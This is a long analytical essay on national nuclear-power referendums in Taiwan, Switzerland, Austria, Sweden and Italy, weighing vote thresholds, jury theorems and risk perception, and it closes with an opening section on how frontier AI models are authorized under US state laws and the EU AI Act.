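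Bulgaria voted on 27 January 2013 on whether to develop nuclear energy by building a new plant. The opposition Socialists had collected signatures to save the Belene project on the Danube, which the government had cancelled the year before, but the governing party removed Belene's name from the referendum question. About 61 percent voted Yes. Turnout was a little over 20 percent, and the result would have been binding only if turnout had reached roughly 60 percent. The law still required a parliamentary debate, and within weeks parliament confirmed the cancellation.

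Kazakhstan held a referendum on 6 October 2024 on whether to build a nuclear power plant. Officially, 71.1 percent voted Yes on a turnout of 63.7 percent, though only about a quarter of voters took part in Almaty, the largest city. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and other news organisations reported that local authorities had refused opponents permission for rallies and that police had detained activists before the vote. Some independent Kazakh monitors reported irregularities at polling stations, while observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, approved of the conduct of the vote. Because opponents could not campaign freely, the result is weak evidence of what Kazakhs would have chosen after an open debate, but it does not show that most of them opposed the plant. The ballot did not specify who would build it, although critics worried about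 dependence on Russia. In June 2025 the government chose Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, to lead construction at Ulken on Lake Balkhash.

### Taiwan's votes of 2018 and 2021

Taiwan's two main parties have disagreed about nuclear power for forty years. The Kuomintang (KMT) built the island's six reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, partly to challenge the KMT's authoritarian style of development, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). When the DPP returned to power in 2016, it wrote a phase-out by 2025 into the Electricity Act, with each reactor to close when its 40-year licence expired.

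In November 2018, Taiwanese voters chose to abolish the legal deadline for phasing out nuclear power. Two months later, the economics minister said there would be no extensions or restarts, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The phase-out continued because removing the deadline did not renew any reactor's licence, and the government could let the licences run out.

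Taiwan's December 2021 vote was on the Fourth Nuclear Power Plant, which the state had approved in 1992 and sealed in 2015 without ever running it. The question, as Taipei Times (2021) translates it, was whether the plant "should be activated for commercial operations". It did not mention safety checks, yet the plant was years away from being able to run. In its official case against the proposal, the cabinet (行政院) said that the contract with the original supplier had to be renegotiated, the digital controls replaced, and safety work added because of Fukushima. It expected a restart to take another six to seven years even after the first two problems were solved.

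Taiwan's 2021 referendum proposal on the Fourth Nuclear Power Plant lost by 4,262,451 votes to 3,804,755 (Focus Taiwan, *REFERENDUMS 2021/4th Nuclear Power Plant referendum defeated*, 2021). Three unrelated proposals, including one on food safety, failed on the same day by almost the same margins (Su, Shih and colleagues, *Voters say ‘no’ to all four referendum questions*). This suggests that many people voted for or against the government and paid less attention to the plant itself.

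### A Yes that depended on the regulator

On 13 May 2025 the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, which together held a majority in the legislature, changed the law to let reactors run for 60 years. Four days later Taiwan's last operating reactor, the second unit of the Maanshan plant at the southern tip of the island, shut down when its licence expired. The legislature then called a referendum on restarting the plant. The National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform's *Referendum to restart the Maanshan Nuclear Power Plant rejected*, a statement by opponents, notes that this was Taiwan's first national referendum without a public petition, and that voters had 95 days to prepare.

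The ballot of 23 August asked whether Maanshan should keep producing electricity "once the competent authority has confirmed that there are no safety concerns", as translated in Focus Taiwan's *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* (2025). The competent authority was the Nuclear Safety Commission, Taiwan's nuclear regulator. Taiwanese referendums can cover laws, principles for new laws and major policies. According to World Nuclear News' *Date set for Taiwan referendum on nuclear restart*, the election commission accepted the question as a major policy matter because it was about energy.

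On paper, the wording leaves the regulator to determine whether the plant is safe and voters to decide whether they want its electricity if it is. The plant can run only if both approve. Voters can answer sensibly without technical knowledge, since a Yes commits them to nothing if inspectors find a dangerous fault. A No is also easier to interpret than in most nuclear referendums, because it comes from someone who either does not want the plant even with the regulator's approval or does not trust that approval.

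The condition added nothing to the law, however. An operator who wants to go beyond 40 years must already apply to the regulator, which has to confirm that there are no safety concerns before it issues a new licence. The legislature explained this in its reasons for the proposal, printed in the official notice from the Central Election Commission (中央選舉委員會, 2025). Maanshan would have needed this approval even if the question had not mentioned it. By including the condition, the legislature in effect told voters that they could leave safety to the regulator. That may have been good advice, and it may also have brought in some Yes votes. The rest of the legislature's case was about supply: the power company's losses, the slow growth of wind and solar power, and the danger of a Chinese blockade to an island that imports nearly all its fuel.

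To confirm that there are "no safety concerns", the regulator also has to judge what risk is acceptable. Suppose a voter would accept a core damage frequency of up to 1 in 100,000 per year, and the regulator later approves the plant at 1 in 20,000. The voter has said Yes to five times the highest risk they would accept. The ballot didn't state a risk limit or let voters choose one, so it left to the regulator much of the decision that a referendum is supposed to give to the public.

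Holding the vote in August 2025, before the regulator had investigated the fault near the plant, made this worse. *反對核三重啟 穩健能源轉型*, a statement by academics urging a No vote, complained that the legislature had called the vote without any assessment of safety, technology or cost. It argued that the active Hengchun fault passes about 900 metres from the most important part of the plant, and that an earthquake there could shake the ground at 1.384 g (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object), while the plant was built to shut down safely at up to 0.72 g. These figures come from opponents, and exceeding a design value does not mean that a reactor would fail, but the regulator would have to investigate a fault so close.

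Someone who believed the academics but trusted the regulator could have voted Yes and expected the regulator to refuse the licence. The academics' campaign for a No therefore made most sense to people who doubted that the regulator would refuse. It also made sense to people who feared that a Yes vote would make refusal harder, which seems reasonable. The conditional question works as intended only if the regulator feels as free to refuse after the vote as before it. The Swiss MoratoriumPlus proposal of 2003 would have avoided some of this difficulty by giving voters a report on the old plant before they voted.

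### How 74 percent fell short

A Taiwanese referendum passes if Yes votes outnumber No votes and reach a quarter of the electorate. With 20,002,091 people entitled to vote, the Maanshan proposal needed 5,000,523 Yes votes. 中央選舉委員會's *114年全國性公民投票案第21案投開票結果表* (2025) gives the official result as 4,341,432 Yes and 1,511,693 No. Yes votes made up 74.2 percent of valid votes but only 21.7 percent of the electorate, so the proposal fell 659,091 votes short. Turnout was 29.5 percent, and at the same level of support, about 34 percent would have been enough.

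The table compares this vote with the ones before and after it. The 2026 figures are preliminary.

| Date | Proposal | Yes | No | Turnout | Yes votes as share of electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Dec 2021 | Start the Fourth Nuclear Power Plant | 3,804,755 | 4,262,451 | about 41% | 19.2% |
| 23 Aug 2025 | Run Maanshan again if the regulator finds no safety concerns | 4,341,432 | 1,511,693 | 29.5% | 21.7% |
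| 28 Nov 2026 | Abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 7,434,677 | 4,557,768 | 62.8% | 37.2% |

Between 2021 and 2025 the Yes side gained about 540,000 votes, while the No side lost 2.75 million. If as many people had voted No in 2025 as in 2021, the Yes share would have been 50.5 percent. The two votes are not directly comparable because the plants and questions were different, but the 74 percent Yes share in 2025 was clearly due more to opponents staying home than to people changing their minds. Unlike opponents of repeal in Italy, these people gained nothing by staying away, because a No vote in Taiwan does not help a proposal reach the threshold. Many probably expected the proposal to fail without their votes.

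Turnout depended heavily on what else was on the ballot. On the same day, districts in Nantou, Hsinchu County, Taichung and New Taipei voted on whether to recall seven KMT lawmakers. Yes votes in the referendum passed a quarter of the electorate in only three places, all of which had recall votes: Nantou (33.4 percent), Hsinchu County (30.6) and Taichung (26.7), according to county figures in 中央選舉委員會's *114年全國性公民投票案第21案投開票概況表* (2025). KMT supporters had an extra reason to turn out there, and they mostly favoured the plant.

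Most voters in Pingtung, the county that contains Maanshan, supported restarting the plant, but their 57.2 percent of valid votes was the proposal's lowest share anywhere in Taiwan. In Zwentendorf, by contrast, residents voted for their plant although Austria as a whole rejected it. The next lowest shares in Taiwan were in Kaohsiung and Tainan, with 64.9 and 66.5 percent. Both are DPP strongholds in the south, like Pingtung, so party loyalty may explain Pingtung's result just as well as fear of the reactor does.

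### The restart goes ahead anyway

The government continued to consider a restart after the referendum failed. Firstpost's *Taiwan nuclear referendum fails to meet legal threshold* (2025) reports that President Lai Ching-te of the DPP said on the night of the vote that Taiwan might reconsider advanced nuclear technology if safety improved. In November 2025, the economics ministry approved an assessment by Taiwan Power Company (Taipower), the state utility, of its closed plants and declared that restarting two of them was feasible.

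Taipower applied to the regulator for a restart in March 2026. Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026) reports that the application covered both Maanshan and Guosheng, a plant near Taipei that closed in 2023, while World Nuclear News mentions only Maanshan. The regulator reviewed the documents, inspected the site and asked local government, residents and civic groups for their views. In September it announced that it had finished reviewing the restart plan.

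The regulator has yet to give the confirmation that the 2025 question described. According to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026), Taipower still has to inspect the plant and submit another report, and is assessing the plant's ageing, radiation and earthquake resistance. The regulator will check all this on site. Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister, has said that Maanshan could run again as soon as 2028. Taiwan can follow the procedure that the failed referendum proposed because the legislature had passed the new licensing law three months before the vote, and the law did not depend on the result.

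### A second question without the condition

The KMT put nuclear power on the ballot again on 28 November 2026, together with local elections. A 2025 change to the referendum law had again allowed referendums to be held alongside elections, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). This time the question was whether people supported using nuclear power to revitalise the economy, as a way to abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. It did not mention the regulator or any particular plant.

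The proposal passed with 62 percent of valid votes, down from 74 percent in 2025, but more than twice as many people took part, and the Yes votes exceeded the threshold by 2.4 million. Most Yes voters may not have thought hard about reactors. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), hardly saw the subject in the campaign, even on KMT leaflets, and thought the party had used it to bring its supporters to the polls. Still, the No vote also tripled from the year before, so the result is a better measure of opinion than the 2025 vote.

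On election night the cabinet said that it would respect the result, but it put back the condition that the ballot had left out, saying that nuclear power could return only if safety was assured, the waste problem had a solution and there was social consensus. 陳 (2026), in *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過*, reports that opponents similarly said the result did not entitle anyone to ignore costs and risks. The same article explains that the authorities must now take the steps needed to carry out the result and may not reverse it for two years. But the result does not itself repeal the legal provisions behind the phase-out or license a reactor.

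The regulator can investigate safety, and engineers and local authorities can at least look for a waste site, but it is much harder to say what would establish consensus. In September, the DPP's Chuang Jui-hsiung said that voters would ultimately decide the issue through the referendum, though he also listed the regulatory hurdles that would remain. On 1 December, three days after the vote, Premier Cho Jung-tai said that fully developing nuclear power, or removing the "nuclear-free homeland" from the law, would need a higher degree of social consensus, according to 台灣大紀元's *廢非核公投過關 立委籲政府3個月提新能源架構* (2026). He did not say how much support would be enough.

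## What the votes have in common and where they differ

Most nuclear referendums have been about a law, a policy or a closing date, and only a few about a single plant. The two tables compare ten votes. They leave out Kazakhstan's because opponents there could not campaign freely. They also leave out several votes that resemble those included. The major accidents are Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011).

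| Vote | On the ballot | Who framed the question | Threshold | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978 | Starting one finished plant | Governing Socialists | Majority of votes | Still in force after 48 years |
| Switzerland, February 1979 | Local veto over new plants | Citizens' committee | Double majority | Failed; a stricter licensing law passed three months later |
| Sweden 1980 | Three phase-out plans | Parties in parliament | None (consultative) | Phase-out repealed after 30 years |
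| Italy 1987 | Three rules that helped nuclear power | Opponents of nuclear power | Turnout above half | Rule on foreign plants reversed after about 17 years |
| Switzerland 1990 | Ten-year moratorium; phase-out | Citizens' committee; Social Democrats | Double majority | Moratorium ran its full ten years |
| Switzerland 2003 | Closing dates; longer moratorium | Anti-nuclear association | Double majority | Both failed; still no closing dates |
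| Italy 2011 | Rules permitting new plants | Opposition party | Turnout above half | New nuclear law after 15 years |
| Switzerland 2016 | Closure after 45 years | Green Party | Double majority | Failed; still no closing dates |
| Switzerland 2017 | Energy law with a ban on new plants | Parliament | Majority of votes | Parliament voted to lift the ban after nine years |
| Taiwan 2025 | Restarting one plant if the regulator finds it safe | Opposition majority in the legislature | Yes votes from a quarter of the electorate | Failed; the utility applied for a restart seven months later |

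| Vote | What the regulator had decided | Time since the last major accident | Party positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978 | 53 partial permits, final permission probably open | None yet | Socialists for the plant; People's Party divided |
| Switzerland, February 1979 | Nothing on future plants | None yet | Social Democrats for the veto; centre-right against |
| Sweden 1980 | Six reactors in use, two more approved for fuel | 12 months | Three camps that cut across left and right |
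| Italy 1987 | No reactor on the ballot | 18 months | Socialists and Communists for repeal; Christian Democrats neutral |
| Switzerland 1990 | Five reactors licensed | 4 years | Social Democrats for a phase-out; government against both proposals |
| Switzerland 2003 | Five reactors licensed | 17 years | Social Democrats and Greens for; government against |
| Italy 2011 | No application to examine | 3 months | Opposition for repeal; prime minister for a boycott |
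| Switzerland 2016 | Five reactors licensed, one of them shut for checks | Nearly 6 years | Greens for; government and centre-right against |
| Switzerland 2017 | Three sites suitable in principle | 6 years | Swiss People's Party against; most others for |
| Taiwan 2025 | Restart not yet reviewed | 14 years | Kuomintang and Taiwan People's Party for; Democratic Progressive Party against |

Austria's result was the closest and has lasted the longest. Voters rejected the Zwentendorf plant by less than a percentage point, and the country has never run a nuclear power plant. In Italy, 94 percent of voters chose repeal in 2011, but parliament passed a new nuclear law fifteen years later. How long a result lasted seems to have depended less on the size of the majority than on what politicians had to do to honour it. Austrian politicians only had to leave one plant switched off, and they agreed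 that only a second referendum could reverse the first. Swedish politicians had to close twelve reactors that came to supply nearly half the country's electricity, and they repealed the phase-out without another vote.

Voters did not always reject nuclear power after an accident. Within two years of an accident, Italians voted against it twice and Lithuanians once, but most Swedish voters chose to complete their reactors, and most of the Bulgarians who voted wanted a new plant. Austrians had voted No before any of the three accidents.

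Party positions also varied more than the later division between left and right suggests. Austria's Socialists argued for the Zwentendorf plant, while in Sweden a former farmers' party led the opposition to reactors. According to Menzi, in the Swiss vote of February 1979 the nationalist right joined the left in supporting the local veto, and the two large trade union federations made no recommendation. Several parties later changed sides, sometimes because of a rival or an approaching election.

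The threshold affected who voted. Fisher and Renwick (2016), in *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums*, counted 268 national referendums in democracies since 1990, excluding Switzerland. Of the 109 initiated by citizens, 83 won a majority of the votes cast, but only 22 passed, mostly because of quorums. Where a quorum lets opponents win by staying at home, as in Italy, the Yes share is large and misleading. Switzerland has no quorum, so opponents turn out. Swiss voters decided seven initiatives against nuclear power between 1979 and 2016, and only the 1990 moratorium won a majority of voters.

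### Did a vote ever overturn a regulator?

Voters in national referendums have never voted on whether to confirm or reject a regulator's finding that a reactor was safe, so no national vote has reversed one. Taiwan's 2025 question came closest to mentioning such a finding, but it left the finding to the regulator. The Austrian act mentioned safety, but the question on the ballot paper was only whether the act should take effect.

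A No vote can make a permit worthless. Zwentendorf's owners had 53 permits and could not use the plant. The voters did not necessarily contradict the ministry's engineers. A town can refuse a factory because of the traffic, or because it wants a park there, without claiming that the fire inspector who approved the building made a mistake.

In Sweden, the vote and the regulator agreed, since the referendum cleared the way for two reactors that the regulator had already approved.

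The Swiss proposals for closing dates would have come closest to overruling a regulator, because they would have shut reactors that the authorities allowed to run. In 2016 many members of parliament decided according to whether they thought the plants were safe, but a fixed age limit does not depend on a plant's condition, and both proposals lost. Politicians have gone further than voters. Italian governments closed working plants after a referendum that did not require them to, and the Swiss government suspended three applications within days of Fukushima, although the regulator had found all three sites suitable in principle.

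A Yes vote has not forced a regulator to approve a reactor either. In November 2026, Taiwanese voters chose to abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy in a referendum that named no particular plant. The regulator must still complete its checks before the Maanshan plant, the subject of the failed 2025 referendum, can restart.

### If voters were estimating a danger

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published an argument for trusting large numbers of people with a question of fact. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a plant's core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per year. Suppose also that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as more people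 vote.

With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or 64.8 percent.

If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. With 10,001 voters, the majority will be right about as often even if each voter has only a 51 percent chance. About 3.18 million people cast valid votes in Austria in 1978. If each had independently had a 50.1 percent chance of being right, the majority would have had a more than 99.9 percent chance.

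This argument for referendums on reactor safety is strong only if its assumptions hold. If each voter is even slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. Nobody has shown that ordinary voters are right more often than not about core damage frequencies, which even engineers find hard to estimate.

The Austrian results also show that the voters were not both independent and equally competent. If they had been, every province would have had almost the same Yes share. Voters in Vorarlberg cast roughly 125,000 votes, so chance alone would have moved the province's result by about 0.3 percentage points either way. Its Yes share was 34 points below the national figure. People in Vorarlberg may have been far better or far worse judges of reactors than other Austrians, but it is more likely that years of argument about the Swiss reactor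 across the border had influenced many of them at once.

A secret ballot does not solve this problem, because voters who cannot copy each other in the polling booth have still read the same newspapers and heard the same politicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such common causes usually make voters' errors coincide, so a large crowd can be wrong together.

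In a made-up example, three parties have the support of 45, 35 and 20 percent of a million voters. Each party has a 60 percent chance of being right about a reactor, independently of the others. Three quarters of each party's supporters follow its advice, and everyone else decides alone, also with a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority is right only if at least two parties are, which happens 64.8 percent of the time. The million voters are no more likely to be right than the three in the first calculation, and adding another million would not help.

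About three quarters of Swedes voted for their own party's line in 1980, although many would have chosen it without the party's advice. The parties weren't making independent estimates of the danger either, since the Social Democrats had created Line 2 partly to avoid sharing an option with the Conservatives.

Whether following a party is a mistake depends on how the party reached its opinion. If each party in the example consulted good engineers and was right 90 percent of the time, the majority would be right 97 percent of the time, far more often than a citizen who decided alone. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, the philosopher David Estlund argues that opinion leaders do not by themselves rule out independence, and that deferring to them can make the whole group more reliable under certain conditions.

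A more realistic version of the theorem allows for evidence that misleads everyone. Suppose the evidence available to the public points to the right answer in seven cases out of ten and to the wrong one in the other three. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right then approaches 70 percent rather than 100. Voters in nuclear referendums mostly share the same evidence, because few have any beyond media reports about accidents, experts and shortages.

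All these versions of the jury theorem require an answer that is correct regardless of the vote. There is one for the core damage frequency. But the decision to start a plant also depends on what people value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. A jury theorem could apply to the whole decision if they do. Otherwise, two Austrians who agreed about the danger but voted differently could both have been right.

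### Campaigns, party advice and what voters learn

In Switzerland's February 1979 vote, about 15 percent of No voters seem to have voted against their own intentions, and in 2003 more than a third of voters could not describe one of the two nuclear initiatives they had just decided on. Critics of direct votes can cite these findings as evidence that people decide without understanding the question. But a survey after the vote cannot show whether people know more at the end of a campaign than at the start.

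In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns*, the Geneva political scientists Petitpas and Sciarini tracked public opinion day by day before two Swiss votes in June 2023, on a climate law and a minimum tax for large companies, and two Californian votes in 2022 on sports betting. On each of the last forty days, they interviewed a new random group from a panel they had recruited, on average 59 people in Switzerland and 40 in California. They asked people which way their preferred party recommended voting and how far they agreed with three arguments for the proposal and three against. They did not reveal who had made each argument, and they asked about the arguments before asking about the vote, so that people would be less likely to fit their answers to their choice.

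Knowledge rose in all four campaigns. By the end, about 80 percent of people with a preferred party knew its advice on the climate law, and slightly more than half knew its advice on the tax. In California, most still did not know their party's advice. On average, people answered "don't know" to fewer than one of the six arguments. Over the campaigns, people's votes also matched their views of the arguments more often.

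The average level of understanding was less impressive than the improvement. Over the forty days, 56 percent of answers on the climate law and 44 percent of answers on the tax were consistent with the person's view of the arguments. These figures are somewhat too low because the researchers counted people who were undecided or had nearly balanced views as inconsistent. The researchers also concede that closer agreement with a party may reflect obedience rather than learning.

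The campaign over the climate law was fierce, while the one over the tax was quiet. The 1978 vote on Zwentendorf and the 2016 Swiss vote on reactor closing dates were more like the climate law vote, so voters had a good chance to learn about the issue. Switzerland's 2003 initiatives shared the ballot with seven other proposals, which is closer to the situation in California and may explain why so many people could not say what the initiatives proposed.

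Voters can also choose reasonably well without knowing the details. Petitpas and Sciarini cite a study by the political scientist Arthur Lupia, who found that poorly informed Californians voted much like well-informed ones on insurance reform if they knew what the insurance companies wanted. Someone who knew only that the electricity companies opposed a closing date could have used that fact in the same way. But other researchers have found that Swiss voters adjust their views of the arguments to fit their party's position during a campaign. When they do, their estimate of the danger comes partly from the party's advice, so it cannot be an independent check on that advice.

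The claim that voters are ignorant is exaggerated for prominent votes with clear questions, but fair for some of the others. During a campaign, people mostly learn who supports a proposal and why. Nobody has shown that campaigns also improve their estimates of how likely a reactor is to fail.

Campaigns also tend to move voters towards the status quo. Fisher and Renwick compared the results of 99 referendums with polls from the last ten days before each vote. On average, the status quo did 3.3 percentage points better than in the polls. Excluding 19 cases in which the polls were wrong by more than ten points, the average was 1.5 points. The tendency was not reliable, since the side favoring change won a majority in 12 of the 16 votes where it polled between 50 and 60 percent.

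These figures cover only the final days. Rinscheid and Wüstenhagen (2018), in *Divesting, Fast and Slow*, tracked support for the Swiss closing dates over the whole 2016 campaign and found a fall several times as large. Uncertain voters have a reason to prefer what they know, which can protect existing reactors or prevent new ones. In Switzerland this caution favoured reactors that had run for decades, and in Austria it may have worked against one that had never started, since polls had pointed to a clear Yes. If the same doubts lead people to keep an old reactor and refuse a new one, the two results are weak evidence of which is more dangerous.

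A change also usually fails when the government opposes it. Fisher and Renwick found only 21 referendums in which the prime minister publicly opposed the change, and the change took effect after only one of them, the 2011 vote on divorce in Malta. Their count was preliminary and seems to have missed the Italian repeals two weeks after the Maltese vote, which passed although Prime Minister Berlusconi had urged people not to vote.

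### What an accident changes

An accident is evidence about how often reactors fail, so it is reasonable for voters to react to one. If the world had 400 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be one damaged core every 25 years on average. The chance of two or more accidents in any seven years would be about 3 percent, yet Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were seven years apart. This calculation exaggerates the surprise, because the period was chosen to include both accidents, and the Chernobyl reactor had a design that western countries did not use. Still, people could have raised their estimate of the danger in 1986 without panicking.

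If people were revising an estimate of reactor risk, though, the change should last until new evidence arrives. In slides on public attitudes, Poortinga (2014) contrasts researchers who expect opinion to return quickly to normal after an accident with others who expect a lasting change. Studies support both views. In Sweden, the effect of Three Mile Island on opinion faded within six months, before the referendum.

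Chernobyl's effect lasted longer in the Netherlands. For *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, researchers questioned the same Dutch citizens two months before the accident and one, six and nineteen months after it. Their attitudes toward nuclear energy became more hostile at first and had partly recovered by the sixth month, but at the end of 1987 they were more hostile than in any earlier round. A vote in the autumn of 1986 might therefore have gone differently from one a year later.

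Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, matched an annual Swedish survey with the fallout recorded in each municipality. Immediately after Chernobyl, support for nuclear power was significantly lower where more fallout had landed, but the gap began to shrink in the late 1980s. Experiencing contamination could affect how much risk people in these areas would accept, even though they had learned no more than other Swedes about the safety of Swedish reactors.

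After the Fukushima accident, trust in nuclear safety and regulation fell significantly in Japan, while British attitudes did not change significantly, according to UKERC's *Survey into public perceptions of nuclear energy before and after the Fukushima*, a summary of national surveys from 2005 to 2011. If people had treated the accident as evidence about reactors in general, the British should have become more worried too, but the Japanese had also learned something about their own companies and regulator.

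Comparisons across many countries are less certain. In *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) used a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, taken shortly after the accident. They tested whether distance, press freedom, existing reactors and new construction explained the changes in opinion, and argue that earlier research had misunderstood the role of such differences. A single survey after an accident depends on people remembering what they thought before it. The Dutch researchers, who could check this, found only a weak relationship between how much people said they had changed their minds and how much they actually had.

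*Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* reports that in Switzerland after the accident, attention to the disadvantages of nuclear power stayed high, while coverage of its benefits returned to roughly its earlier level. A Swiss voter in 2016 would have heard much more about the benefits than one in the spring of 2011, without any change in the reactors.

### If voters were giving or refusing consent

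A referendum could also be a way for people to accept or refuse a danger, whatever its size.

Research on which risks people accept began in 1969, when the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits. He argued that society's habits reveal what it finds acceptable. People seemed to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, that were about a thousand times as high as the risks they accepted when imposed on them. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein doubted that habits reveal what people would choose if they had a say, so in 1978 they and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate thirty activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power.

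The psychologists then compared such ratings with those of experts. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty items, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the non-experts estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list. They thought that a disastrous year could be about a hundred times worse. Experts mostly used "risk" to mean expected deaths per year, while the non-experts meant something broader.

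Fear of radiation in general cannot explain the difference. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) notes that the public sees nuclear power and waste as very risky but worries little about medical x-rays or radon, a natural radioactive gas. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste as less risky than the public does, and x-rays and radon as more risky. According to Slovic, trust in those who manage a technology is one factor in whether people accept its risk.

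Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. As in the original, they told participants that the task was similar to voting on legislation about nuclear power, handguns or road safety. One group of 33 judged the risk of death from each activity, giving the safest a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion. Everyone then rated the activities on nine scales from 1 to 7. The table gives some of the averages.

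| | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (safest = 10) | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| Involuntary (7 = fully) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Controllable by those exposed (7 = fully) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Kills many people at once (7 = fully) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded (7 = fully) | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Fatal if something goes wrong (7 = certainly) | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

Participants rated nuclear power the most involuntary, uncontrollable, dreaded and fatal of the thirty activities, and almost level with commercial aviation for killing many people at once. They thought scientists knew its risks nearly as well as those of the average activity.

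The participants also said how much safer each activity would have to be before they found it acceptable. They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer and cars about five to eight times safer, although they thought cars less risky. They rated handguns the riskiest of all but considered that risk about acceptable as it was. In 1978, people tended to want greater safety improvements for the activities they thought riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

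The sample was small, so the individual figures are rough. Fox-Glassman and Weber also cannot say whether the relationship disappeared because attitudes had changed or because they had recruited a more varied group. But their results show that how large people think a risk is may be a poor guide to whether they accept it, and a ballot records only whether they accept it.

In his 1987 review *Perception of risk*, Slovic argued that the public's idea of risk is broader than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns. People living near a reactor depend entirely on its operator for their safety, whereas a driver can slow down in fog. An accident that empties a whole region also destroys the community that would otherwise help the victims. Fairness is a concern too, because the whole country gets the electricity while the danger is greatest near the plant, and future generations will have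 to look after the waste without having used the power. A better estimate of core damage frequency would not resolve any of these concerns.

These concerns can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose a reactor would cause an average of one death a year, almost entirely because of the very small chance of a disaster, and the coal plant that would replace it would cause twenty through air pollution. Voters who refuse the reactor because they dread a disaster are accepting an average of nineteen more deaths a year. They may think this is worth it to avoid losing a region, but they should know how many more people would die. In the Swiss campaign of 2016, opponents of the closing dates at least made voters consider the alternative by warning of German coal power.

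The Swiss votes look more like consent to reactor risk than estimates of it. Surveys in 1979 and 1990 found that many voters who rejected limits on nuclear power doubted its safety but expected the alternatives to be worse. The Italian vote of 1987 also fits consent better, because support for repeal was lowest for the rule on plants abroad, where the risk would fall mostly on others. Party loyalty complicates this reading too, since a Swede who chose Line 2 out of loyalty to the Social Democrats was neither estimating the danger nor clearly consenting to it.

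Consent also requires a chance to refuse, and Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently had no option to vote for. A national majority cannot make a risk voluntary for the people it outvotes. Foreign neighbours, such as the people of Vorarlberg who feared the Swiss reactor at Rüthi, have no vote. Among the proposals in the tables, only the Swiss initiative of February 1979 would have required separate consent from the people living around a plant. Basel-Stadt, near the planned reactor at Kaiseraugst, voted 69 percent in favour, but the initiative failed.

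## Could a public vote authorize frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers and some of the companies that build these models warn that one could help a terrorist make a biological weapon or could escape human control. Either could kill people who had never used AI, in countries with no AI industry. No country has held a national vote on whether a company may build or release a frontier model, but campaigners and political theorists have begun to demand some form of public consent.

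### Who authorizes a model today

In the United States, where the strongest models come from, the developer decides whether to train a model, use it internally and release it. State laws mostly control what the developer must disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. They must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), this report must give the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model and may do so even if the report describes a serious danger, unless its own framework rules that out.

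New York and Illinois have passed similar laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A yearly audit cannot replace a licence, because a company may release several models between audits.

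Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to send comparable information to regulators instead of publishing it. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. European regulators therefore have some control over models on the market, but a developer does not need a licence to release one.

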